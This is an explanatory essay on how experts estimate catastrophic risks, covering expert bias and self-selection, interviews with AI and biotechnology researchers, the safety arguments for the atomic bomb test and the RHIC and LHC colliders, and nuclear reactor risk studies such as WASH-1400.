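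Doubt about experts' accuracy matters more for catastrophic risks. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, argue that experts estimate probabilities well when they get regular feedback and have a reason to attend to it. American weather forecasters meet both conditions and do very well. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but when researchers asked them how often certain hands occur, they did no better than other people, apparently because they had no reason to pay attention. Experts on a disaster that has never happened get no feedback at all, so they can know much more than the public about how it might happen and still be no better at estimating its probability.

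### Stakes, self-selection and knowledge

When insiders rate a danger lower than outsiders do, their stake in the field may have changed their judgement, they may have chosen it because they already saw little danger in it, or they may know more. All of these can be true at once.

Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist who studied attitudes to nuclear power, raised the possibility of self-selection, in which experts form their view of a risk first and then decide, partly because of it, to train in the subject. This can have a large effect even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 students think a technology is dangerous, and that 5% of these worried students go on to develop it, compared with 20% of the others. Then 15 of the 155 developers, or about 10%, will be worried. If 20% of the worried students and 5% of the others go on to study the technology's harms, 60 of those 95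 researchers, or 63%, will be worried. The two groups of experts will disagree deeply, although all of them formed their opinions before they became experts. When people choose a field because of what they believe about its dangers, the share of experts who are worried is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Knowledge can explain some differences that look like bias. CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018) describes a study in which experts on nuclear waste and radiation rated every hazard of nuclear technology as low but rated radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. So they were not unconcerned about radiation in general. Radon causes many lung cancers, so they may have known which radiation to fear. But nobody can blame radon on the nuclear industry, so a stake in that industry would also explain their ratings.

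But expert knowledge often leaves room for other influences. Slovic and colleagues gave the Canadian toxicologists a table of results from four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight people agreed with a US government panel on all four. Those who saw stronger evidence were more likely to be women, to think nuclear power risky and to trust people in authority. Views on nuclear power are irrelevant to whether a chemical causes tumours in rats, so general attitudes were affecting a technical judgement. Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that this happens particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. Anyone assessing an unprecedented catastrophe is also working at those limits.

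Better studies could separate these causes. Researchers could ask students about a technology before they choose a career and ask them again ten years later. If those who joined the industry were already less worried as students, that would be self-selection. If they became less worried afterwards, they would have either learned something or acquired a stake in the industry. To tell these apart, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups would have similar knowledge but different interests. They could also show toxicologists identical data on a chemical, randomly described as their own employer's product or a competitor's. Any difference in the answers would have to come from their stake in the product. Researchers could also teach outsiders the technical material and see whether their views moved towards those of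 insiders. The surveys above did none of this, and Slovic and colleagues concede that they could not determine the causes of the differences between employers.

### Who is most certain?

Insiders who build a technology may see it very differently from insiders who rely on it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how Americans judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that certainty depends on a person's distance from the work. Engineers are uncertain because they have seen the awkward test results and the assumptions behind the published figures. People who are committed to the technology but did not produce the knowledge about it, such as programme managers and military users, are the most certain. Opponents of the technology and supporters of rival ones are very uncertain because they distrust the institutions involved. MacKenzie called this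 pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle.

The toxicology surveys fit the certainty trough in one respect. Toxicologists were much less confident than the Canadian public (51% against 82%) that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will do so in humans, even though animal tests are their main method. Only 43% of the Canadian toxicologists thought that experts could accurately estimate the health risks of chemicals in the environment. But the certainty trough is about how sure people are, not how large they think the danger is. A missile engineer can be unsure of a missile's accuracy without thinking it worse than advertised. If MacKenzie is right, the people to worry about are managers, investors and officials who repeat the engineers' estimates without sharing their doubts.

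The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen tested the idea on climate scientists and disagreed with part of it. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), based on her fieldwork among American climate modellers, she argued that the people who build a model are not always the best judges of its weaknesses. Modellers had put years of work into their simulations, and some came to treat the results as though they described the real atmosphere. Scientists who worked mainly with weather observations were often more critical. Lahsen also found it hard to separate producers from users, because a climate model is too big for anyone to know all of it, and each modeller relies on parts that others wrote. The same is true of many modern technologies. Her work is a reason to consult people who understand a method well but have not built their careers on it.

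### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists might also understate a danger because their profession values restraint. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), propose that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones because an alarming claim can make a scientist look emotional or unobjective. Climate scientists publish many predictions that others can check, so their record can show whether scientific norms push predictions in one direction. Since these scientists do not create the danger they study, their record is not evidence about whether researchers excuse their own work.

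Their best example is sea level rise. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. In its next report, in 2007, the IPCC projected a total rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100, but it left out any future acceleration in the flow of the polar ice sheets because it did not trust the available models. Estimates that individual scientists published soon afterwards ran as high as two metres. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than those in the report.

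Climate scientists' caution might come entirely from the fact that their critics punish overstatement heavily, rather than from scientific norms. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. When warm weather prevented it, newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said that NASA would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues answer that geologists showed the same caution when no industry or party was attacking them. In the 1980s many resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, and one palaeontologist wrote that his colleagues favoured the explanation that caused "minimum astonishment".

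The evidence for a general bias toward underestimation is weaker than the evidence about sea level rise. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's first report predicted more warming than occurred, that later temperature predictions were about right, and that its statements about hurricanes were close to those of other experts. Some of the reviews they cite use much of the same data, so those reviews don't independently confirm each other. The two-metre estimates are also predictions, which nobody can check until the end of the century. The IPCC's 2007 report also erred in the other direction when it stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim the panel later withdrew.

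Some later climate models also overestimated warming. Several of those that researchers prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report implied that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the Earth by more than 5°C. The IPCC compared this with past climates and recent warming, judged 2.5 to 4°C to be the likely range, and adjusted its projections instead of averaging the models. This shows that a less dramatic conclusion can be the better supported one, though it doesn't refute Brysse and colleagues, whose theory is about what scientists choose to report, not how models represent clouds.

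Brysse and colleagues also suspect that groups that have to agree on a report lean further towards restraint than individuals do. If so, a group's report would usually express less worry than its members feel. Berg's committee on recombinant DNA is a counterexample, since it expressed more worry than its members felt. Committees may well understate danger when they have to agree on a projection and overstate it when they have to agree on a precaution.

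### What AI and biotechnology researchers say in interviews

Researchers may also fail to assess a danger because they would rather think about something else. Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 people for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology. Many were senior, and four fifths worked in the United States. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered catastrophic risks and how to govern them.

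The clearest theme in the interviews was what Nathan and Hyams call the "engineering mindset", a curiosity about how things work that crowds out interest in policy. One senior AI researcher would have preferred not to think about governance at all, because it was "boring and distressing". Another interviewee thought most people working to make AI more capable would oppose any governance of their research. A computer scientist said colleagues knew somebody would have to build institutions to control advanced AI, but "they're just thinking that it's somebody else's job."

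Many interviewees presented themselves as unusual among their colleagues in caring about these questions. They then discussed policy in detail, often for a neighbouring field. One researcher who was used to the safety norms around DNA synthesis was "amazed" that people who design new proteins had nothing similar. With so many researchers seeing themselves as unusual, they may be underestimating how many of their colleagues care. But people who agree to be interviewed about catastrophic risk are probably more interested in it than most, so the interviewees may have been right about their colleagues.

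The study is about attitudes to governance and does not show how large these researchers thought the risks were. Nathan and Hyams chose their interviewees for variety, not to form a representative sample. They also submitted the paper in January 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday politics, so AI researchers may answer differently now. Much larger surveys are a better guide to what the field believes. The interviews are more useful for showing how a field can neglect a danger without anyone judging it to be small.

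Leaving the problem to others is reasonable only if they are dealing with it. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), by Nathan and Hyams, reports interviews with 16 people who work on policy for the same technologies, including officials of the British government, the US Congress, the European Commission and the United Nations. Most doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe. Early in 2020, a United Nations policy lead on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

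## How did physicists decide that their experiments would not destroy the Earth?

During the Second World War, physicists had to work out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Around the turn of this century, they had to work out whether a particle collider could convert the Earth into an exotic kind of matter or create a black hole that would swallow it. They wrote down their arguments, and critics have since examined them step by step. This record lets us judge how well the physicists reasoned about the dangers, which a survey of how worried scientists are cannot do.

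### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to plan the atomic bomb, and one of them, Edward Teller, asked what it would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb's heat started this reaction, and the reaction heated the surrounding air enough to keep going, it might spread through the whole atmosphere. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an account by Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

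Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out a full argument in the Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a reaction every time two nuclei touched, which exaggerates the gain. The air loses energy because its hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, so any reaction that started would die out.

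The three physicists were uneasy about how small the margin was. The ratio of energy losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees it was only about two. They then asked whether a bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. It would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius, which would take the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of fuel even if all the bomb's energy went into the air. A hydrogen bomb might come closer, but radiation leaving so large a fireball would hit electrons on the way out and carry off even more of their energy, through an effect that Compton himself had discovered in the 1920s. The physicists expected this to stop the reaction.

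In its conclusion, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some less simple way than the one it analyzed. It called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Bethe (1946) had sounded much surer that March in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where he wrote that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins" and would not ignite the air, the water or the earth. He wrote that the air around such a bomb reached about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star, and that stars contain the same elements without exploding. The two accounts are compatible because Bethe was describing the margin for real bombs, while LA-602 considered the worst temperature anyone could imagine.

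Compton worried for longer. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he had told her it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, and that he had set a limit on the acceptable chance. Kent gives this limit as three in a million and the calculated chance as slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, about nine times smaller. With roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, a three in a million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths.

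The source of either number is unclear. Kent points out that nobody could derive a probability from LA-602. In the 1970s Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did state the figure, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with the human race. According to Bethe, Compton had not seen the calculations, which may be why he was less sure than the people who did them. MacKenzie's certainty trough would lead us to expect a manager to be more sure than they were.

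Later work has supported Bethe. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that the oceans could burn only if they contained twenty times more deuterium (heavy hydrogen) than they do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. But physicists had less evidence in July 1945. That October, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because their conclusions about the test had rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to play up the earlier uncertainty.

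The physicist Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures rather than nuclei, raised a different objection in a letter to Bethe in March 1946. He wrote that, to an outsider, the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe seemed very weak. Bethe could not answer this objection with calculations, and half a century later physicists still had no agreed limit on acceptable risk.

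### Strangelets at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. A reader named Walter Wagner asked *Scientific American* whether the collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but mentioned another hypothetical danger, the "strangelet". According to *Scientific American*, this exchange set off a wave of newspaper stories. In July, Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999) reported that Brookhaven had issued a press release denying any chance of disaster. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the panel that the laboratory's director appointed to examine the question did not finish until the end of September.

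The panel's four members were Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. All four received research money from the US Department of Energy, which was also paying for the collider.

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain a third kind, the strange quark, and some theorists think such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. Nobody has found any. A strangelet with a positive charge would be harmless, because it would surround itself with electrons and behave like an unusual atom. One with a negative charge would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and then attract another nucleus. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) described how this process would end, with the whole Earth turned into a ball about 100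 metres in radius.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) argued that several unlikely things would all have to be true for a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, to destroy the Earth. Strange matter would have to be stable even in very small lumps. The stable form would have to be negatively charged, although theory strongly favours a positive charge. The collisions would also have to produce a strangelet, which would be like making an ice cube in a furnace, because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot. Extrapolating from how nuclei form in weaker collisions, the team put the chance of making a typical dangerous strangelet during the collider's lifetime at about 2 in 10<sup>35</sup>.

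But physicists cannot calculate the properties of strange matter reliably, so both groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they have been striking the Moon for about 5 billion years. Busza and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei had hit iron in the lunar surface about 10<sup>28</sup> times at relevant energies. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years. If such collisions could destroy the Earth, they should have destroyed the Moon long ago.

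Both groups recognised a weakness in the comparison. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet it produces moves fast and will probably break apart when it hits another nucleus. At RHIC, two beams collide head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly enough to survive. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until it formed new stars, and would then destroy those stars in explosions like supernovae. In the calculation below, p is the chance that one collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet.

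1. Over 10 billion years, cosmic rays would have left an average of about 10<sup>16</sup> × p strangelets in each star.
2. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> × p of them a year.
3. Astronomers observe about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. They would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again, which is 0.0025 a year.
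4. Therefore p is less than 10<sup>-19</sup>.

Multiplying the bound for one collision by 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions gives a ten-year risk of less than 2 in 100 million. Dar and colleagues wrongly concluded from this bound that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. In that time the machine would produce 10<sup>19</sup> collisions. If the risk per collision were as high as the bound allows, they would make one killer strangelet on average, and the chance of making at least one would be about 63%.

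### How the panel changed its wording

The table gives the bounds that Busza and colleagues derived from the Moon in the revised version of their paper, and the bound from supernovae. The last column multiplies each bound by the 6 billion people then alive.

| Evidence | Assumption about what makes strangelets | Ten-year risk is below | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron hitting iron, even at lower energies | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
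| Moon | Only gold-like nuclei hitting iron, even at lower energies | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron hitting iron, only at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon | Only gold-like nuclei hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | Up to 6 billion |
| Supernovae | Only very heavy nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

The panel thought the first row was the most realistic, because theory suggested that lower energies were better for making strangelets and that iron was nearly as good as gold. The lunar bounds were ten times weaker in the first version of the paper, but Kent records that the panel still described bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

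Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, wrote to the panel that nobody would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth. The panel withdrew the phrase. In the revised version, its members said they did not attempt to decide "what is an acceptable upper limit". They also admitted that on the worst assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", and relied on theoretical arguments.

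In 2015, Kent guessed how the four distinguished physicists on the panel had made this mistake. He thought they had reasoned that if RHIC were almost certain to make a killer strangelet, cosmic rays would have made 10,000 or more on the Moon, and the Moon could not possibly have survived. That is correct, but it only rules out near-certain disaster. If the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made about one killer strangelet on the Moon on average, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival would then be unsurprising, so it can't exclude a risk of that size.

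The correction reached fewer people than the original claim. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the unrevised text.

### 120 expected deaths

Kent's main objection was to the idea that the bounds were reassuring by themselves. A 2 in 100 million chance sounds negligible, and he compares it to an American's annual risk of dying in a shark attack. But this risk falls on everyone at once:

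2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> × 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 120 expected deaths

He asked what would happen if the collider were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, say through a radiation hazard. No government would let it run. Risk analysis usually assumes that people dislike gambles and that killing a thousand people is at least a thousand times as bad as killing one. On those assumptions, a small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number of people, which is 120 for a chance of 2 in 100 million. A bound that high therefore could not show that the experiment was acceptably safe.

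Kent also compared the supernova bound with British rules for nuclear waste disposal, which set the highest acceptable risk of an event that might kill about five people at one in a million a year. To keep expected deaths equally low with 6 billion lives at stake, the annual risk has to be below about 10<sup>-15</sup>. The supernova bound is 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> a year, which is two million times too high. Counting the people who might live in the next billion years would lower the limit by a further factor of ten million, though Kent accepts that this is controversial.

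Álvaro De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the subject and co-wrote the supernova paper, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A better reply was the "asteroid test" discussed by some officials at Brookhaven and CERN, which would allow any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe us out, about one in a billion per year. Kent answers that we don't let a factory kill 10,000 people a year on the grounds that far more die of natural causes. The most serious reply to Kent is that he leaves out the benefits of physics. He grants that these count, but says that a laboratory making this argument would have to tell the public that the risk was worth taking, whereas Brookhaven had told them there was no risk.

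The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not show that RHIC endangered 120 people, or anyone. If the theoretical estimate of 2 in 10<sup>35</sup> is roughly right, the expected deaths are far too few to matter by any of Kent's standards. Kent was right, however, to criticize the panel's reasoning. The panel assessed the physics well but then, without noticing, gave an opinion on how much risk the public should accept, a subject on which its members were amateurs. Kent therefore wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. He also wanted a limit set before anyone calculated the risk, because a laboratory that sets its limit afterwards can always choose one that its machine will meet.

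### Black holes at CERN

The 1999 panel had dealt with black holes in about a page. Its members calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions would be weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of at least 10<sup>22</sup>, and called the idea of strong gravitational effects at any foreseeable accelerator "a pipe dream". Within two years, other theorists suggested that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was then building, might produce black holes if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's reassurance. This did not make RHIC more dangerous, but it shows how quickly the basis for a confident theoretical argument can change.

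CERN published one safety report on the LHC in 2003 and commissioned another as the machine neared completion in 2008. The second report revisited the earlier arguments using results from RHIC, which had by then been running for several years. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano analysed black holes separately and in more detail. Ord and colleagues single out Giddings and Mangano's paper as a good example of how to bound a risk, because it contains three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails.

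Giddings and Mangano first argued that any black hole the LHC made would evaporate almost at once. Stephen Hawking predicted such evaporation in the 1970s, but nobody has observed it, so Giddings and Mangano showed that it follows from several different physical theories. They then considered what would happen if the black holes were stable. Cosmic rays would have been making them on Earth for billions of years, and the Earth's matter would have stopped any that kept an electric charge, giving them time to consume the planet. Since the Earth has survived, the LHC's black holes could be uniquely dangerous only if they were both stable and able to lose their charge quickly, and our present understanding of physics suggests that no black hole would have both properties.

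Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that black holes made in a collider would be stable and neutral. If the extra dimensions were smaller than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet would otherwise last. If the dimensions were larger, a black hole could grow quickly. But then cosmic rays would also have created black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. These would have destroyed the stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

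The third argument still depends on theory, because physicists have to calculate how fast a black hole would grow inside a star. But it uses different parts of physics from the first, and anyone who knows enough astrophysics can compare its predictions with observations of stars.

### Who could check the physicists?

Critics complained that the LHC's safety studies were all the work of physicists, who had an obvious interest in the machine. Mangano worked at CERN and also served on the 2008 safety panel. Almost everyone who understood the subject had such ties, as Johnson's count of the world's particle physicists shows, and a panel of complete outsiders could not have calculated how a black hole grows inside a neutron star.

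A safety finding can be slightly more credible when it comes from a rival laboratory. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* points out that a delay at Brookhaven could have benefited CERN, yet Dar and colleagues, who all had posts at CERN, found Brookhaven's RHIC safe. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because CERN was planning a similar experiment called ALICE and would have suffered from a general scare. But they also reported that their method gave ALICE a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller than RHIC's and advised more work on it, which they would probably have left out if they had wanted only to protect their employer.

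Outsiders found mistakes in the panel's work, although one of them, Kent, was himself a physicist and thanked CERN for financial support. Kent corrected the panel on acceptable risk. Both he and Wagner, whose letter had started the scare, corresponded with the panel about a gap in the supernova argument. A strangelet that lasted for a second would have time to react with nuclei in the laboratory, but in space it would decay long before it reached a star. The panel added this possibility to its paper and thanked them both. It rejected another of Wagner's ideas, that positive strangelets could also grow without limit, because electric repulsion would prevent them from fusing with other nuclei. Kent (2000) listed further gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, but stressed that they did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

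Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom found the remaining problem, which is that people can exist only where no catastrophe has happened. This problem is most serious for another scenario the panel considered, in which a collision makes empty space collapse into a different state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and leave nobody to notice it. By contrast, we would survive to see supernovae in other galaxies. After correcting for the problem, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

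It is largely true that competent people could check the arguments that the colliders were safe, and their checking improved those arguments without overturning the conclusion. But much of this checking was unpaid, some of it came after the machine had started, and no one had the job of making Brookhaven respond.

Lawyers have proposed ways to fill this gap. The American judge Richard Posner suggested in his book *Catastrophe* (2004) that a federal board should review hazardous research and have the power to forbid it. Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) argues that a judge asked for an injunction against a collider can examine how scientists reached their conclusion, even if the court can't settle the physics. A judge could have seen, for example, that Brookhaven announced its conclusion before its panel had reported. Either reform would give outsiders power over an experiment, but they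 would still depend on physicists to tell them whether the calculation was right.

### If the safety argument is wrong

Johnson reports that physicists have not published any odds of a black hole disaster at the LHC, but that Mangano, speaking at a conference in Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup>. The formula of Ord and colleagues shows how to read such a number. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound safety argument, it adds up the chance of catastrophe in the only two possible cases:

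P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A figure like 10<sup>-40</sup> can only be P(X | A), the risk of disaster if the argument is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is. No human argument of this length is reliable enough to make that product nearly as small, unless a disaster would be almost impossible even if the argument failed.

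Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that the supernova argument is flawed by counting its steps, of which there are about 30. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%.

For example, suppose the risk is 2 in 100 million if the supernova argument is sound, and there is a 0.3% chance that it isn't. Only the first column below changes.

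| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe | Compared with the original figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in a million | About 150 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 in 100 million | About 15% higher |
| 1 in a billion | 2 in 100 million | Practically the same |

The answer depends almost entirely on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which the formula does not supply. That chance has to be multiplied by the chance of error, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error would overshadow the supernova estimate only if a flawed argument left a chance of catastrophe above about 1 in 5,000. Ord and colleagues leave out this condition when they write that such a chance of error in even one step would overshadow the estimate. A mistake in counting supernovae does not make strangelets stable or negatively charged, so a physicist who trusts the theoretical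 arguments could reasonably choose the bottom row. Someone who suspects that physicists misunderstand strange matter altogether would choose a higher row, since the same misunderstanding could undermine both kinds of argument.

The formula also cannot show that an experiment is dangerous or that anyone should cancel it. Ord and colleagues thought the 2008 report should not settle the question of the LHC's safety, and called for an interdisciplinary group to estimate the missing numbers. They also recommended that one team of experts try to assess the risk objectively while a second tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other in turn. At Brookhaven, the second team's role fell largely to Kent, Wagner and others who chose to write in.

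## How did nuclear engineers' accident estimates compare with the accidents?

No collider has caused a catastrophe, so critics could check the physicists' estimates only by examining the arguments. Nuclear engineers' estimates can also be compared with actual accidents. Engineers have estimated the chance of a serious reactor accident since the 1950s. By the end of 2012, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and several had melted down. Even the worst forecasts were of tens of thousands of deaths, not the end of civilisation, so this record mainly shows how well a field estimates rare accidents.

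### The study that the Atomic Energy Commission regretted

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. In 1957, while preparing a law on compensation for reactor accidents, Congress asked how bad an accident could be. WASH-740, a report by Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage if a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling and containment building both failed. After polling experts, the AEC put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million a year for each reactor, but conceded that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

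*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the official historian of the agency that now regulates American reactors, describes what followed. Opponents of nuclear power used WASH-740 to support their case, and a later AEC chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, called it an "albatross around our necks". In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update, which estimated even worse consequences simply because reactors had grown. The AEC hoped to put these in context by estimating the probability of a major accident. One contractor could conclude only that the probability was no higher than one in 500 reactor-years, while a method that relied partly on judgement gave figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The staff considered these estimates useless. The AEC published none of the update and refused to give it to anti-nuclear groups or to Senator Mike Gravel,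 promising Gravel a new study instead. It had a good reason to withhold the probabilities, but it also withheld the consequence estimates, which were better founded.

Around 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff and reactor manufacturers disagreed about how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. The staff estimated about one time in 1,000, and experts in three countries gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. General Electric's figure was less than one in 400 trillion, even though a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

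### How the Reactor Safety Study worked

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the new study. Hanauer wondered whether they dared attempt it "till we really know how", and Rasmussen warned that the results would be imprecise. Nearly 60 experts worked on the study, which came out as WASH-1400 in October 1975. By then Congress had abolished the AEC and given its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

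WASH-1400 was the first full *probabilistic risk assessment* of a nuclear plant, which means that it estimated the chance of an accident by combining the estimated chances of the failures that lead to it. The method works like this:

1. The analysts choose something that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimate how often it happens.
2. They draw an *event tree*, which runs forward in time. It splits at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure, and every path ends with the core either safe or melted.
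3. For each safety system they draw a *fault tree*, which runs backwards from the system's failure to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves, lost power and human mistakes that could cause it.
4. They fill in the failure rates of the parts. Where two independent parts must both fail, they multiply the chances. Where either failure is enough, they add them, which is nearly exact when the chances are small.
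5. They multiply the chances along each path of the event tree and add up all the paths that end in a melted core.

For example, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough. Each pump independently fails one time in 100, so both fail one time in 10,000. But they share a power supply, which fails one time in 1,000. The cooling therefore fails about 11 times in 10,000, and the core melts about once in 900,000 reactor-years. An analyst who forgot the shared power supply would estimate one meltdown in 10 million reactor-years, a frequency 11 times too low.

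Engineers call this kind of omission a common-cause failure, and it is the method's greatest weakness. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, the physicist Raju (2014) illustrates it with the Fukushima plant in Japan, which had 13 backup diesel generators. If each generator had a one in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once.

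WASH-1400 estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Its executive summary put the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people at about one in a million a year, the same as the chance that a meteorite would. This comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident. In the study's worst case, as quoted in *All About Meltdowns* by the campaign group CCNR, 3,300 people would die soon after the accident and another 45,000 would die of cancer over the following 50 years.

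In 1975, the NRC's chairman called the Reactor Safety Study "an objective and meaningful estimate". Rasmussen and Hanauer had been much less sure, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict. The NRC's own history of the study, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), acknowledges that some AEC officials had wanted to use fault trees to prove reactors safe, and that the study's summary stated its low probabilities with an assurance that "belied its underlying uncertainty".

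### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Fierce criticism of the study led the NRC to ask the physicist Harold Lewis in 1977 to lead an outside review. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had "greatly understated" its margin of error. The figure might be too low because the analysts had missed some accidents and handled failures with a common cause badly, or too high because regulators had insisted on cautious assumptions and operators can improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed.

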